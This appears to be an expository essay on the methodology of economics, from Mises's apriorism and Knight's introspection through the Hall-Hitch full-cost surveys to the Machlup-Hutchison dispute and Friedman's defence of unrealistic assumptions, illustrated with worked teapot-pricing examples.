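The difficulty, which Simon's formula exposed, is that the action axiom does not imply the maximization postulate. Under the axiom, a person pursues some end in every act, but the end can be new each time. The postulate requires a single ranking that fits all the person's acts. The shopper whose choices among tea, coffee and juice ran in a circle acted on purpose each time, but no single ranking fits her choices. Rothbard could answer that her values changed in between, but then the axiom places no restriction on what she chooses.

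Even if an axiom is certain, the theorems deduced from it are certain only if the deductions are valid. Scheall reports that in a 1936 paper the mathematician Karl Menger examined economists' supposed proofs of the law of diminishing returns and found that they often fell short of what logic requires. Mises wrote to Menger that he had learned a great deal from the paper. Scheall finds no sign that Mises claimed less for the axiom afterwards.

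In his later work Mises suggested that evolution had given the human mind its a priori categories. Scheall considers this incoherent, because evolution is itself a kind of experience. A defender could reply that our ancestors' experience spares us from having to learn the categories ourselves. But evolution favours habits of thought that help a species survive, and these may be false, so this reply means giving up Mises's claim to certainty. The philosopher Barry Smith willingly gives up that claim. His *In Defense of Extreme (Fallibilistic) Apriorism* argues that scientific observation always presupposes certain categories, but allows that we may be mistaken about them.

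### Knight's third kind of knowledge

Although Knight did not belong to Robbins's camp, he too defended knowledge gained by introspection in "What is Truth in Economics?", his 1940 review of Hutchison. In his 1934 review of Robbins's *Essay*, quoted by Econlib, he had described the book as "a transplanting onto English soil" of Austrian economics.

Knight argued that our knowledge of human interests and purposes is distinct from both sense observation and logical proof, and that the basic propositions of economics belong to this third kind of knowledge. In his view, they are about something real, so they are not tautologies, but the methods of physics cannot establish them. He compared a person who denied that people have interests to a blind man faced with colour.

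Knight held that behaviour is economic because of its aim, and since people can fail to achieve their aims, no record of results can show whether someone was economizing. Suppose a camera in a grocer's shop records a woman handing over coins and leaving with a packet of tea. The film shows where the coins and the packet went, but not whether she was buying the tea or rehearsing a scene for a play. If she finds at home that she has picked up decaffeinated tea by mistake, she was still trying to buy the ordinary kind.

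That makes it hard to test the postulate just by watching, but it does not rule out other evidence, such as what the woman says when she opens the packet or whether she goes back to exchange it.

Knight also claimed that one cannot assume the opposite of Gossen's law and still talk sense about economic behaviour. The law, named after the nineteenth-century German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen, is that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. The opposite assumption is intelligible, however. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on tea and coffee at £1 a packet, and that t packets of tea and c packets of coffee give her satisfaction of t² + c². Each packet of tea then adds more than the last. Five packets of each give her 50, while ten packets of tea give her 100, so she spends everything on one drink. If her satisfaction is instead √t + √c, each packet adds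 less than the last. Five of each then give her about 4.5 and ten of one about 3.2, so she buys both.

The reversed law therefore predicts that people will spend all their money on one thing, and almost any grocery receipt refutes this. The law may hold in special cases, as when a collector cares most about the last stamp in a set. Knight was right that people who obeyed the reversed law in everything would lead very strange lives, but we know this partly from seeing how people live.

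Knight's other main claim was that economists would use economic theory to judge any proposed test. If an experimenter reported that shoppers preferred to pay £4 for tea they could have had for £3, most economists would question the experiment before the theory, suspecting that the shoppers had misread the labels or taken the price as a sign of quality. Physicists also question the experiment first when a result looks impossible, but they check their suspicion separately. An economist could do so here by reading the labels aloud or telling the shoppers that both packets came from the same batch. Knight's claim is a serious objection to testing only if economists would reject every unfavourable result, in which case their theory would be in the same position as Hutchison's law about gases.

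Hutchison (1941) replied to Knight in a paper with the same title as his book, *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*. He did not reject introspection, having accepted its use in economics in the book. He agreed entirely with Knight that testing is a social activity, in which people compare and correct one another's observations, but he did not accept that this divides economics fundamentally from the natural sciences. He answered Knight's examples of mistaken everyday observations but seems to have missed their deeper point, that checking even a simple observation takes some theory.

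In a further response in 1941, Knight made a partial concession. He wrote that theoretical economics and theoretical physics did not ultimately differ except in degree, but that the difference was so large that one should treat it as a difference in kind. Robbins had said almost the same thing about the herrings. The concession weakens Knight's position as it does Robbins's, because if the propositions of economics differ from those of physics only in degree, some observation should be able to count against them.

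### Hayek's division

In an address of November 1936, Hayek had already limited how much introspection could prove. He argued that a person's actions are in equilibrium with one another when they all belong to a single plan that she made based on what she believed at the time. The theorist takes those beliefs as given, true or false, and deduces what she will do. Hayek called this reasoning the pure logic of choice and considered it a priori. It applies to her actions only until she learns something that makes her change her plan.

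The plans of different people in a society may not fit together. Hayek's example was house-building. Suppose brickmakers and plumbers are preparing materials for 100 houses, while buyers are saving enough for only 80. Each person's plan may be sensible, and each could confirm this by reflecting on it. Some of the builders will still be disappointed, and none of them could discover this by introspection, because the conflict is between their plans and other people's.

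Economists usually assume that people in this position learn, so that their expectations become more accurate and their plans fit together. Hayek insisted that this is an empirical claim that should in principle be verifiable. He admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when it happens and how people's knowledge changes.

Under this division, the pure logic of choice can be certain, but it cannot explain why brick prices fall when the builders find too few buyers. Hutchison could accept most of that. According to *Terence Wilmot Hutchison*, Hutchison attended Hayek's lectures and found him a more sympathetic figure than Mises, whose apriorism he opposed all his life.

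### When introspection disagrees

Suppose two economists disagree about whether a man called A prefers tea to coffee at today's prices. Robbins thought a dispute of this kind was easy to settle scientifically. The economists could ask A or, if they did not trust his introspection, offer him both drinks at those prices and watch what he did. Both methods are sensible, but they rely on evidence from A, and neither economist can settle the matter by examining her own preferences.

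A disagreement about a general law is harder to resolve. Suppose one economist finds by introspection that each further cup of tea means less to her, while another finds that each further stamp in his collection means more to him. If the law of diminishing marginal utility covers everyone and every good, his report refutes it. She may answer that he has misunderstood his own feelings, but then introspection is fallible, and she needs some other way to decide which of them is mistaken. Nassau Senior had argued in the 1820s that economics rests on a few propositions familiar to almost everyone. As Scheall recounts, he later warned that an economist's own mental peculiarities would mislead him every time, whereas other people's would mislead him in particular cases.

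Robbins himself refused to rely on introspection to compare how much satisfaction different people get. Suppose A has £1,000 a year and B has £2,000, and each insists that an extra pound would mean more to him than to the other. Robbins saw no way to decide between them, because A cannot look into B's mind and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. He concluded that such comparisons have no place in science, although people make them constantly and may have good practical reasons to.

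But if A may infer from his own case that B has preferences, it is unclear why A may not also infer that B feels hunger much as A does. Robbins's reason was that observers can check B's preferences by asking him or watching him choose, but have no such check on how strongly he feels. That is a good reason to treat the two claims differently, but it makes the outside check decisive rather than introspection.

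Introspection also reveals little about which utility function a person has. Robbins wrote that the people in economic theory could be pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics or a mixture of these, and that economists take their valuations as given. An economist may find on reflection that she prefers three cups of tea to two, and two to one. The numbers 10, 16 and 19 represent that ranking with gains that shrink from 6 to 3, but 1, 4 and 9 represent it equally well with gains that grow from 3 to 5. If only the ranking counts, her sense that the third cup added less than the second has no place in the theory. To avoid this problem, economists of the 1930s were restating Gossen's law in terms of how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. John Hicks proposed calling it the law of increasing rate of substitution, though Robbins preferred the old name.

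Introspection, then, can support the modest generalization that people have aims, prefer some things to others and often choose accordingly. Facchini (2007), in *Apriorism, Introspection, and the Axiom of Action*, treats introspection as a form of qualitative induction, which seems a better description than Mises's. The economist notices something in her own case and extends it to others, and this inference is only as good as the resemblance between them. Human beings often resemble one another closely. They have similar bodies and needs, and they have learned words such as "want" and "prefer" from one another, in situations where they could see what the speaker was doing.

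Mises relied on the resemblance between economists and the people they study when he wrote that we can grasp the meaning of an action because we are human beings. Machlup later required something similar of economic theories, that the actions they assume be understandable to us. The inference from our own experience is weaker when the agent is less like us. An economist who has been thirsty has some idea why a stranger buys a drink, but her experience gives her much less reason to think that a language model prefers anything when it writes "I would choose tea."

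## Business surveys and Machlup's case for indirect testing

Economists who distrust introspection can ask other people how they make decisions. In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists asked British businessmen how they set prices, and R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the answers in 1939. In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester published a study of how employers adjust employment when wages change. Both studies directly tested the postulate that firms maximize profit, because the researchers questioned the people who were supposed to maximize it. Machlup replied in 1946, and in 1955 he argued more generally that economists do not need such direct tests.

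### What the businessmen said

A hypothetical pottery spends £4 on clay, fuel and wages for each teapot it makes, and £300 a week on rent and other overheads however many it makes. It can sell 75 teapots a week at £10. Each £2 cut in the price adds 25 sales, and each £2 rise loses 25. At £10 its weekly profit is 75 × £6 − £300 = £150, while at £8 or £12 it would be £100. In the textbook theory, the owner finds the best price by comparing marginal revenue, the amount one more sale adds to her takings, with marginal cost, the amount one more teapot adds to her costs. She expands output until the two are equal. To do this deliberately, she has to know how strongly her sales respond to her price.

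Most of the businessmen instead followed a rule that Hall and Hitch named "full cost". They added up the direct cost of an article, a share of the overheads at some normal volume of output, and a margin for profit. For the pottery, with a normal volume of 75 a week, that might be £4 + £4 + £2 = £10. *Lee's Post Keynesian Price Theory* (2013), a post on the blog Social Democracy for the 21st Century that draws on a history of the episode, reports that the businessmen did not generally estimate how sales respond to price or equate marginal revenue with marginal cost. Nitzan (1992) describes them as quite indifferent to maximizing profit.

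The full-cost rule and the theory both give a price of £10 only because the margin happens to be £2, and they give different prices when demand falls. Suppose that shops want 50 fewer teapots a week at every price. The pottery now does best by charging £8 and losing £100 a week, since at £10 it would lose £150. A maximizing owner therefore cuts the price to £8, while an owner who follows the full-cost rule keeps it at £10 because her costs have not changed.

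Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, counted thirty-eight respondents in the Oxford survey, thirteen of them in industries with many sellers. Hall and Hitch mainly studied markets with few sellers, and they did not clearly separate firms that had price agreements with rivals from those that had only a tacit understanding. A few respondents said they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and a larger number said they might charge less when it was exceptionally low. Heflebower cites a similar case from General Motors, which computed its car prices from an elaborate cost formula but usually sold the cars for less.

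These exceptions make the answers hard to interpret. Hall and Hitch thought that a firm's profit margin reflected its optimism and its fear of new competitors, so demand can enter the rule through the margin. The pottery may have settled on £2 after years of trying £1 and £3. In that case, an owner who has never heard of marginal revenue charges the price the theory predicts. Interviews can show how people arrive at a price, but learning whether another price would have earned more requires knowing how much the firm would have sold at that price, and most of the businessmen had never estimated this.

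Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, turned from prices to jobs. In the textbook theory, a firm takes on workers until the last one adds only as much revenue as she costs. If the pottery's tenth worker adds £50 a week, the owner will keep her at a wage of £45 but not at £55, so higher wages should mean fewer jobs. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, recalled the dispute as partly about findings that employers' demand for labour hardly responded to wages, and partly about whether economists could trust postal questionnaires.

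Economists had good reason to ask how to interpret such answers. An employer might write that he hires according to the orders he receives and pays no attention to wages, and this may accurately describe his thinking. But if a rise in wages makes him raise his prices, and the higher prices reduce his orders, he will still employ fewer people and will attribute the change to the fall in orders.

### The driver who overtakes

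Machlup's best-remembered reply, from September 1946, was an analogy with overtaking on a highway. A theorist explaining how a driver passes a truck would have to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the driver's possible acceleration. The driver just "sizes up" the situation and goes ahead. Asking drivers whether they solve equations would be a poor way to test the theory. Machlup thought his critics had made the same mistake when they took businessmen's inability to calculate marginal cost as a refutation of marginal analysis.

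The analogy is a good answer to the objection that maximizing requires arithmetic, but evidence about drivers is still relevant. A researcher with a camera beside the road could record how much room drivers leave, and if they pulled out just as readily in front of fast cars as slow ones, the theory would be wrong. The analogy also holds only if businessmen are as good at pricing as drivers are at overtaking. They may not be, because a driver who misjudges a gap finds out within seconds, while a pottery owner who has charged £10 for years may never find out that £9 or £11 would have been more profitable.

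In 1967 Machlup complained that readers had missed a further implication. The theory predicts that fog will slow traffic and cause more accidents, but not that any particular driver will slow down or crash. Even the general prediction may fail on a nearly empty road, because the few drivers there may all be skilled and confident. He thought price theory likewise could predict how the price of cotton textiles would respond to a rise in wages, but not what a given corporation would charge. The firm in the theory was only a mental link between a change in conditions and a change in prices, and any resemblance to an actual company was "purely coincidental".

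This defence differs from the original one, in which the overtaking driver is a real person who does by skill what the theorist does by calculation. In 1946 Machlup had also written about costs and revenues as businessmen perceive them, and in 1967 he apologized for that sentence because it suggested that the theory was about men one could interview. In the later version, interviews cannot count against the theory at all, but Machlup accepted that where firms are few, economists need a richer model of what each one does. Most of Hall and Hitch's respondents came from outside the industries with many sellers, so by 1967 he was no longer defending the simple model for such firms. Lester, by then a friend and a colleague in the same department, chaired the session at which Machlup gave this account, though neither had changed the other's mind.

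### Fundamental and specific assumptions

Machlup made his wider argument in "The Problem of Verification in Economics", which he read to the Southern Economic Association in November 1954 and published the next year. He placed his own view between two extremes, remarking that criticizing extreme positions is a safe pastime because the critic can count on majority support.

Machlup called one extreme position "extreme apriorism", the view that economics is a system of truths that experience cannot confirm or refute. He cited Mises, Knight and Robbins, though he noted that Robbins thought the postulates came from experience. As he read them, such writers objected to testing the basic assumptions on their own, not to comparing the results with the facts. At the other extreme were the "ultra-empiricists", who would not let economists use a statement at any stage of an argument unless someone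 had independently verified it. They wanted economists to begin with statistics, household budgets and questionnaires. Machlup chose Hutchison as his example of this group, calling him the critic who knew most about logic and scientific method.

Machlup thought the ultra-empiricists went wrong by treating all assumptions alike. His fundamental assumptions included that people act rationally, that they can rank their preferences consistently, and that business owners prefer more profit to less when the risk is the same. His specific assumptions, which this report calls auxiliary assumptions, were factual claims about a particular case, such as that households spend only a small part of their budgets on salt. Together, the two kinds of assumption yield conclusions that an economist can check, such as that a cut in the price of salt will not raise consumption proportionally.

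Machlup gave the fundamental assumptions special treatment because economists use the same few to explain medieval wages, the price of spices in sixteenth-century Venice and the effect of an American quota on Swiss watches. A single case that doesn't fit is a weak reason to discard assumptions that connect so many others. He borrowed the chemist James Conant's maxim that only a better theory, never contradictory facts alone, can overthrow a theory.

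Machlup compared the fundamental assumptions with Newton's three laws of motion. He thought physicists neither can nor need to verify those laws one at a time, and he quoted Einstein to the effect that nobody can isolate a single assumption of mechanics for separate testing. The comparison supports him on one point, since Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, predicts nothing about a planet until somebody adds a law of gravity and the positions of the other bodies. But astronomers measure those positions carefully, and their predictions are so precise that an error of a small fraction of a degree would count as a failure. The case for exempting Newton's laws from separate testing therefore rests on tests far more severe than any that Machlup expected of economics.

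### An import duty in the machine

Machlup drew economic theory as a machine in which an assumed change goes in and a deduced change comes out. The assumed type of action is a fixed part of the machine, while the assumed conditions are interchangeable parts that the economist selects for each problem. He sorted these conditions into three types by how often they need replacing. The type of case changes most often, followed by the type of setting, such as current monetary policy, and then the type of economy, such as its laws and customs.

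One of his 1967 examples was a rise in import duties. Suppose foreign teapots are available in unlimited numbers at £9 each, and many small domestic potteries make teapots that are just as good. Each teapot costs a pottery 10p more to make than the one before, and the fiftieth costs £9. No pottery can charge more than £9, so each makes 50. The government then puts a £2 duty on each foreign teapot.

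| Part of the machine | In the teapot case | How firmly Machlup wanted it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed change | A new duty of £2 on each foreign teapot | Firmly, against records |
| Assumed type of action | Each pottery makes the quantity that earns it most | Not on its own |
| Type of case | Many sellers, identical teapots, rising costs | By casual observation |
| Type of setting | No price freeze, bank credit available | By casual observation |
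| Type of economy | Private ownership, customs officers who collect the duty | By casual observation |
| Deduced change | A higher price and a higher home output | Firmly, against records |

Imported teapots now cost £11. As long as shops still import some, home potteries can charge £11 too, and each raises its output to 70 teapots, the last of which costs exactly £11 to make. Machlup expected a theory of this kind to predict only the direction of the change, not the amounts, so he did not worry much about whether it was realistic. Managers whose profits have gone up may play more golf, so that the pottery makes 65 teapots instead of 70. One vice-president may want to raise prices while another wants to raise output. Machlup saw no reason why either complication should make output fall.

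Changing one condition can remove the effect. Machlup's examples of specific assumptions included a sugar import quota that importers use in full. If a similar quota already limited teapot imports so tightly that imported teapots sold for £12 in the shops, though importers bought them abroad for £9, the importers would be keeping £3 on each teapot. The new duty would take £2 of that £3. The number of teapots on sale would stay the same, so the shop price would stay at £12 and the home potteries would have no reason to make more.

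An economist who had missed the quota would therefore make a false prediction from a sound theory. Yet Machlup advised economists not to be very strict about checking the conditions, since casual and even impressionistic evidence would usually be enough. Later in the essay he pointed out that when nobody can check whether all the conditions hold, no result can count against the theory. He concluded that most tests in economics are "more nearly of the character of illustrations than of verifications" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2015).

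He blamed this on the subject matter, because economic events seldom recur under the same conditions. Many of an economist's forecasts may come true because bad theory and a bad diagnosis cancelled out, or fail because the diagnosis spoiled good theory. He describes the difficulty fairly, but his own advice makes it worse. An economist can find out from a customs office whether importers have used up a quota, and settling for an impression instead means passing up an available test.

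### Action that people can understand

Machlup required the type of action assumed in the fixed part of the machine to be understandable. In this he followed the sociologist Max Weber and Alfred Schutz, a philosopher and friend of Machlup's who had also attended Mises's seminar in Vienna. In the words Caldwell (1982) quotes in *Beyond Positivism*, we must be able to "conceive of sensible men acting (sometimes at least)" in the way the economist postulates. Physicists face no such requirement, because they do not need to imagine themselves as the objects they study. In a footnote, Machlup called neglect of this requirement the only serious flaw in Friedman's 1953 essay, which made successful prediction the test of a theory.

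The requirement would exclude a theory in which potteries set their prices by the phases of the moon, however well the theory forecast those prices. But it is still very weak, because the words "sometimes at least" mean that a theory passes if we can imagine one sensible person acting as it describes. An owner who adds a fixed margin to her costs is at least as easy to understand as one who equates marginal revenue with marginal cost, so understandability gives no reason to prefer the maximizing firm to the one that Hall and Hitch described. The requirement also fits badly with Machlup's later insistence that the firm in the theory need not resemble any real one.

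### Hutchison's reply

Hutchison replied in 1956 with "Professor Machlup on Verification in Economics". He denied being an ultra-empiricist and quoted the rule of testability from his 1938 book, which allows indirect tests. He objected that Machlup appealed to indirect tests too loosely, and asked whether "people maximize" described how people behave or would hold whatever they did. He preferred the statement that consumers can rank their preferences, because it has testable consequences. He also warned that an untested postulate could be used to support sweeping political conclusions, which Mises and others had claimed to deduce from the rationality of all economic action.

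In his rejoinder, Machlup gave the definition of indirect testing that Hutchison had asked for. In an indirect test, an untestable assumption A and testable assumptions B together imply a testable consequence C that follows from neither alone. In the teapot case, A is that potteries maximize profit, B is the duty and the conditions, and C is the rise in home output. A direct test of A would count how many business decisions are consistent with maximum profit. Machlup readily conceded that such a count would reveal failures, some of them large. He still proposed to keep the assumption, because it gives fairly good results in many applications, and to rely on "good judgement" about when, where and how far to apply it.

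If a count of business decisions would turn up failures to maximize profit, as Machlup concedes, then the postulate that firms maximize profit is testable, and it is false of some firms. He can still claim that economists don't need to test it directly as long as it works well enough. Caldwell notes that Machlup was not always clear about whether he thought the postulate untestable or only thought it unnecessary to test.

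Caldwell nevertheless thinks that Machlup had the better philosophy. By the 1950s philosophers of science had largely accepted that scientists test a theory as a whole, through its lowest-level consequences, and Machlup's machine follows that model. Caldwell adds that few of these philosophers would have approved of Machlup's casual attitude to the conditions, and that whether the model suits economics is a separate question.

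Hart (2009), in *Machlup's misrepresentation of Hutchison's methodology*, argues that Machlup failed to provide evidence that Hutchison was an ultra-empiricist. Machlup's own footnotes largely support Hart. One passage Machlup cited against Hutchison dismisses statements that could not *conceivably* be shown to be true or false, which is a much milder standard than requiring each statement to be verified separately. However, Hutchison did want economists to begin with extensive empirical investigation. In his reply, Hutchison also praised the history of demand theory as progress towards more testable assumptions, and Caldwell takes this as a sign that the label fitted after all. But Hutchison could prefer testable assumptions without rejecting all others.

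### Where the blame falls

Suppose an import duty takes effect and domestic output does not rise. Maximization is the fixed part of Machlup's machine, so the economist replaces one of the other assumptions. This seems to settle in advance the Duhem-Quine problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction.

How much a failed prediction should count against the postulate depends on how well the economist has checked the other assumptions. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the potteries maximize profit and, from casual observation, 60 per cent confident that the conditions hold. Suppose also that the two questions are independent and that the prediction is equally likely to fail whichever assumption is wrong. Before the test, the chance that only the conditions were wrong was 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that the postulate was wrong was 0.1. After the failure, her confidence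 in the postulate should fall only from 90 per cent to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 78 per cent.

If she had gone to the customs office, read the price regulations, and become 99 per cent confident in the conditions, the chance that only the conditions were wrong would have been 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. After the same failure, her confidence in the postulate should have fallen to 0.009 ÷ 0.109, or about 8 per cent. So casual checking of the conditions is enough to leave them as the likelier explanation for a failure, even if nobody intends to protect the postulate. Melitz pointed out in 1965 that false auxiliary assumptions also reduce the weight of favourable results.

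Checking the conditions beforehand is therefore the best safeguard. When an explanation comes only after a prediction has failed, an economist can still check what else it implies. If a quota absorbed the duty, importers' margins should have fallen by £2 a teapot, and their accounts will show whether they did. Astronomers did this with Newton's theory. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, they attributed this to an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune close to that position in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one.

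Most astronomers kept Newton's theory despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit until Einstein offered a better one, which fits Conant's maxim. But the maxim protects a theory only from contrary facts, and it assumes that scientists compare the theory with its rivals. Langlois (1985), in *From the Knowledge of Economics to the Economics of Knowledge*, reads Machlup as holding that experience never proves a theory true or false, and that economists can ask only where it applies. Economists who hold this view can still learn from a theory's failures if they specify beforehand where it should work. Machlup did so in 1967, when he confined the simple model to industries with many competing firms. Langlois observes that Machlup's defence leaves the theory applicable to only a very small part of economics.

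Comparing a theory with its rivals also requires cases in which their predictions differ, and many indirect tests do not provide them. The first pottery, which faces its own demand, charges £10 a teapot. If higher wages raise its direct cost from £4 to £6 a teapot, the most profitable price becomes £11, while the full-cost rule gives £12. Both theories predict a rise, so an economist who predicts only the direction will count the result as a success for maximization, though it supports the full-cost rule equally well. A fall in demand is more informative, because the maximizing owner cuts her price and the owner who follows the rule does not. Hall and Hitch's businessmen said they would normally hold their prices when demand fell, though some said they might cut them in a severe slump. An economist could check both statements against old price lists and sales records without asking anyone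 what he was trying to maximize.

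## Friedman's case for judging theories only by their predictions

Milton Friedman exempted nearly all the assumptions of economics from direct testing, whereas Machlup exempted only the most basic ones. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the events it is meant to explain, and that it hardly matters whether its assumptions describe real people. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, counts more than 7,900 citations of the essay, many of them hostile.

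### Tautologies and predictions

Friedman began from the view that science aims for theories that correctly predict things nobody has yet observed. These predictions can be about the past as well as the future. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, an economist can test that prediction by checking the records. Friedman added that the predictions must not be truisms, so he accepted part of Hutchison's standard.

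He also accepted part of Hutchison's charge. He thought every theory is partly a language, which he called "a set of tautologies" and compared to a filing system. Economists file the influences on the price of tea under demand (incomes, the price of coffee) or supply (the weather, pickers' wages). Such a scheme can be useless even though it cannot be false. Friedman thought it worked well for consumer goods, because few influences belong under both headings, and badly for daily movements in share prices. A rumour of a new tax on profits, for example, makes shareholders keener to sell and everyone else less keen to buy, so it belongs under both supply and demand. The other part of a theory consists of substantive hypotheses, which must rule out some possible observations.

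Friedman raised the charge of tautology against both sides of the dispute over business surveys. He wrote that Machlup came "perilously close" to presenting the theory of the firm as a pure tautology. The economist R. A. Gordon had claimed that firms have an irresistible tendency to price at average cost, but accepted that they might charge less to meet competition and more when demand was strong. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict such a claim. The question is fair, and it applies equally to the exceptions that Hall and Hitch's businessmen described.

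For Friedman, the only test of a hypothesis with empirical content is whether its predictions come true more often than those of a rival. Successful predictions never prove a hypothesis, but one that has survived many chances to fail deserves confidence. This view resembles Popper's, and Hoyningen-Huene reports that Friedman and Popper discussed method at length in 1947, at the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of liberal economists and philosophers.

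### Why Friedman thought false assumptions harmless

Friedman pointed out that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone agrees to leave out eye colour and include the traders' costs, but the only way to tell which matters is to see which improves the predictions. A good theory explains much by little, so it leaves out nearly everything about the people it covers. Friedman concluded that an important hypothesis "must be descriptively false in its assumptions".

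Friedman's main illustration came from physics. In a vacuum, a body falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up should therefore land after two seconds, and a real ball comes very close to that, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought that only timing the fall could show whether 15 was close enough to zero. At the same pressure, the formula is useless for a feather. It also does worse for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, even though the pressure at that height is much lower. He concluded that the formula does not really assume a vacuum, and that physicists have to find out where it works and use it there.

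By the same reasoning, Friedman thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds why they had lived so long. Their answers might suggest new hypotheses but could not test old ones. In a footnote, he acknowledged that Lester had also reported how employment responded to an official scheme in Germany and to American minimum-wage laws. This was evidence about predictions, the kind that mattered under Friedman's rule, but he found only one other contributor to the debate, George Stigler, who had discussed it.

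### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman next proposed that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the laws of optics and could move at will. This predicts that leaves will generally be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, where something shades that side. The predictions hold even though leaves don't seek or know anything. Friedman also offered a causal explanation, that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. He preferred this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory, which has had more opportunities to fail, and not because it is realistic.

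In Friedman's second example, an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. Friedman did not believe that players do this. He was confident in the hypothesis because players who could not somehow reach the same result "would not in fact be expert billiard players". That reason depends on what "expert" means. We can infer from it that the player makes his shots, but not how he came to make them or how he would do on a table with a slight slope.

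The third example is the firm that acts as if it knew its costs and demand and chose the plan with the highest expected return. Friedman partly repeated the argument about experts, then explained what could cause firms to behave this way. If an owner decides by habit or chance and her decisions happen to maximize returns, her business prospers and expands. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and survives only with outside money. Friedman called this process "natural selection", and it could fill an industry with firms that look like maximizers even if no owner had tried to maximize returns.

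Hoyningen-Huene reads selection into all three examples. That reading fits the leaves, and it could also fit billiards, since poor players drop out of tournaments. But Friedman's argument about the player does not depend on selection. A bad player can keep playing for decades, unlike a firm that loses money every week, which eventually closes.

Selection is a causal claim, so one can ask when it holds. The pottery that faces its own demand earns £150 a week if it charges £10 a teapot, and £100 if it charges £8 or £12. If there are many such potteries, and their owners choose among the three prices by habit, they all make a profit and none has to close. If weekly overheads rise from £300 to £420, the potteries that charge £10 still earn £30 a week, but the others lose £20 and eventually close. Even with overheads of £300, the more profitable potteries may expand faster. If they grow by 15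 per cent a year and the others by 10, and each group starts with half of the industry, the £10 potteries will have about 71 per cent of it after twenty years. Selection therefore favours the more profitable of the prices that owners have tried, at a speed that depends on how hard conditions are.

Friedman relied even more on "countless applications" in which the hypothesis had not failed. He admitted that this evidence was scattered and extremely hard to document, and he took economists' long use of the hypothesis as a sign of its worth. Long use is weak support, because economists would also have kept using the hypothesis if they had explained away each failure, as Hutchison suspected.

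### The F-twist and Simon's reply

At the 1962 meetings of the American Economic Association, Paul Samuelson named Friedman's doctrine the "F-twist". Herbert Simon spoke at the same session, and Hausman reprints his remarks, which put the theory of the firm into three propositions:

- X: business owners want to maximize profit.
- Y: they can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable plan.
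- Z: prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize profit.

As Simon summarized Friedman, it does not matter if X and Y are false, provided that Z is true. Samuelson and the philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that the truth of Z does not support X and Y, or anything that follows from X and Y but not from Z alone. For example, the pottery's owner could arrive at the £10 price by calculating the most profitable price or by adding a fixed margin to her costs, so predicting that price correctly gives an economist no reason to expect her to cut it when demand falls.

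Friedman could answer that he never inferred X and Y from Z. But he still needed consequences beyond those already checked, because a theory is only useful when we don't yet know what happens.

Simon thought the other critics had conceded too much by treating Z as the part that economists had tested. Nobody had observed whether firms were at their most profitable positions, and he could not imagine how anybody would, since the tester would be no better than the firm at finding that position. The claim that only maximizers survive has the same problem, because nobody can identify the maximizers. Y, however, can be observed, and Simon thought there was vast evidence against it. He wanted economists to find out how owners really decide and to build a new theory of markets on that.

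A defender of Friedman can reply that economists usually test predictions about changes, not levels. For example, they predict that higher costs will raise prices, then check whether prices rose. This is a good reply to the claim that Z is untestable, but the full-cost rule predicts the same rise.

Simon also disputed the lesson that Friedman drew from physics. He argued that physicists reason about vacuums because real conditions are sometimes close to one. Under his principle of continuity of approximation, a theory's conclusions will be approximately right when conditions are close to what it assumes. He therefore considered a false premise "a necessary evil", never a merit, and thought it worth knowing how false it is. The principle also holds for the ball dropped at 30,000 feet, where the formula does worse although the pressure is nearer to zero. The relevant measure is air resistance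 rather than pressure, because resistance slows the ball and grows with its speed. An engineer could predict where the formula would fail by comparing the resistance with the ball's weight.

### Melitz on two kinds of assumption

Friedman treated the assumptions of a vacuum and of profit maximization alike, although they play different parts in a test. The vacuum is an auxiliary assumption. Profit maximization usually serves as what Melitz called a generative assumption, from which an economist derives the hypothesis to be tested.

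Friedman blamed the feather's slow fall on the conditions and kept the law. Melitz objected that if scientists could always do this, no hypothesis would ever fail. He thought the example persuades readers only because they already know how balls and feathers fall. If they had to judge two unknown objects, x and y, the slow fall of y would have to count to some extent against the law.

False generative assumptions cause a different problem, which is that they weaken confidence in how a hypothesis will fare in new cases. Suppose an economist derives from profit maximization the hypothesis that higher wages raise the price of teapots. To test it, she needs to know wages, prices and the surrounding conditions, but not whether owners maximize profits. If they turn out not to, her test is still sound and her hypothesis may still be true. But a false premise has some false consequences, and her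 hypothesis may contain one of them. Melitz's own example was that "all animals can fly" is false but correctly implies that winged animals can fly in a wide variety of circumstances. A naturalist who had watched only sparrows and gulls would not know that the implication fails for ostriches, which have wings but cannot fly.

Melitz also denied that a simple theory must be false. An economist who ignores the colour of traders' eyes assumes only that it makes no difference, not that traders have no eyes. This answers the wheat example well, but it does not cover the assumption that owners calculate marginal cost, because that assumption adds a calculation that real owners do not make. Hoyningen-Huene makes a similar distinction. A physicist can gradually correct the formula for falling bodies by adding air resistance, but no series of small corrections can turn a theory in which billiard players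 solve equations into one in which they do not.

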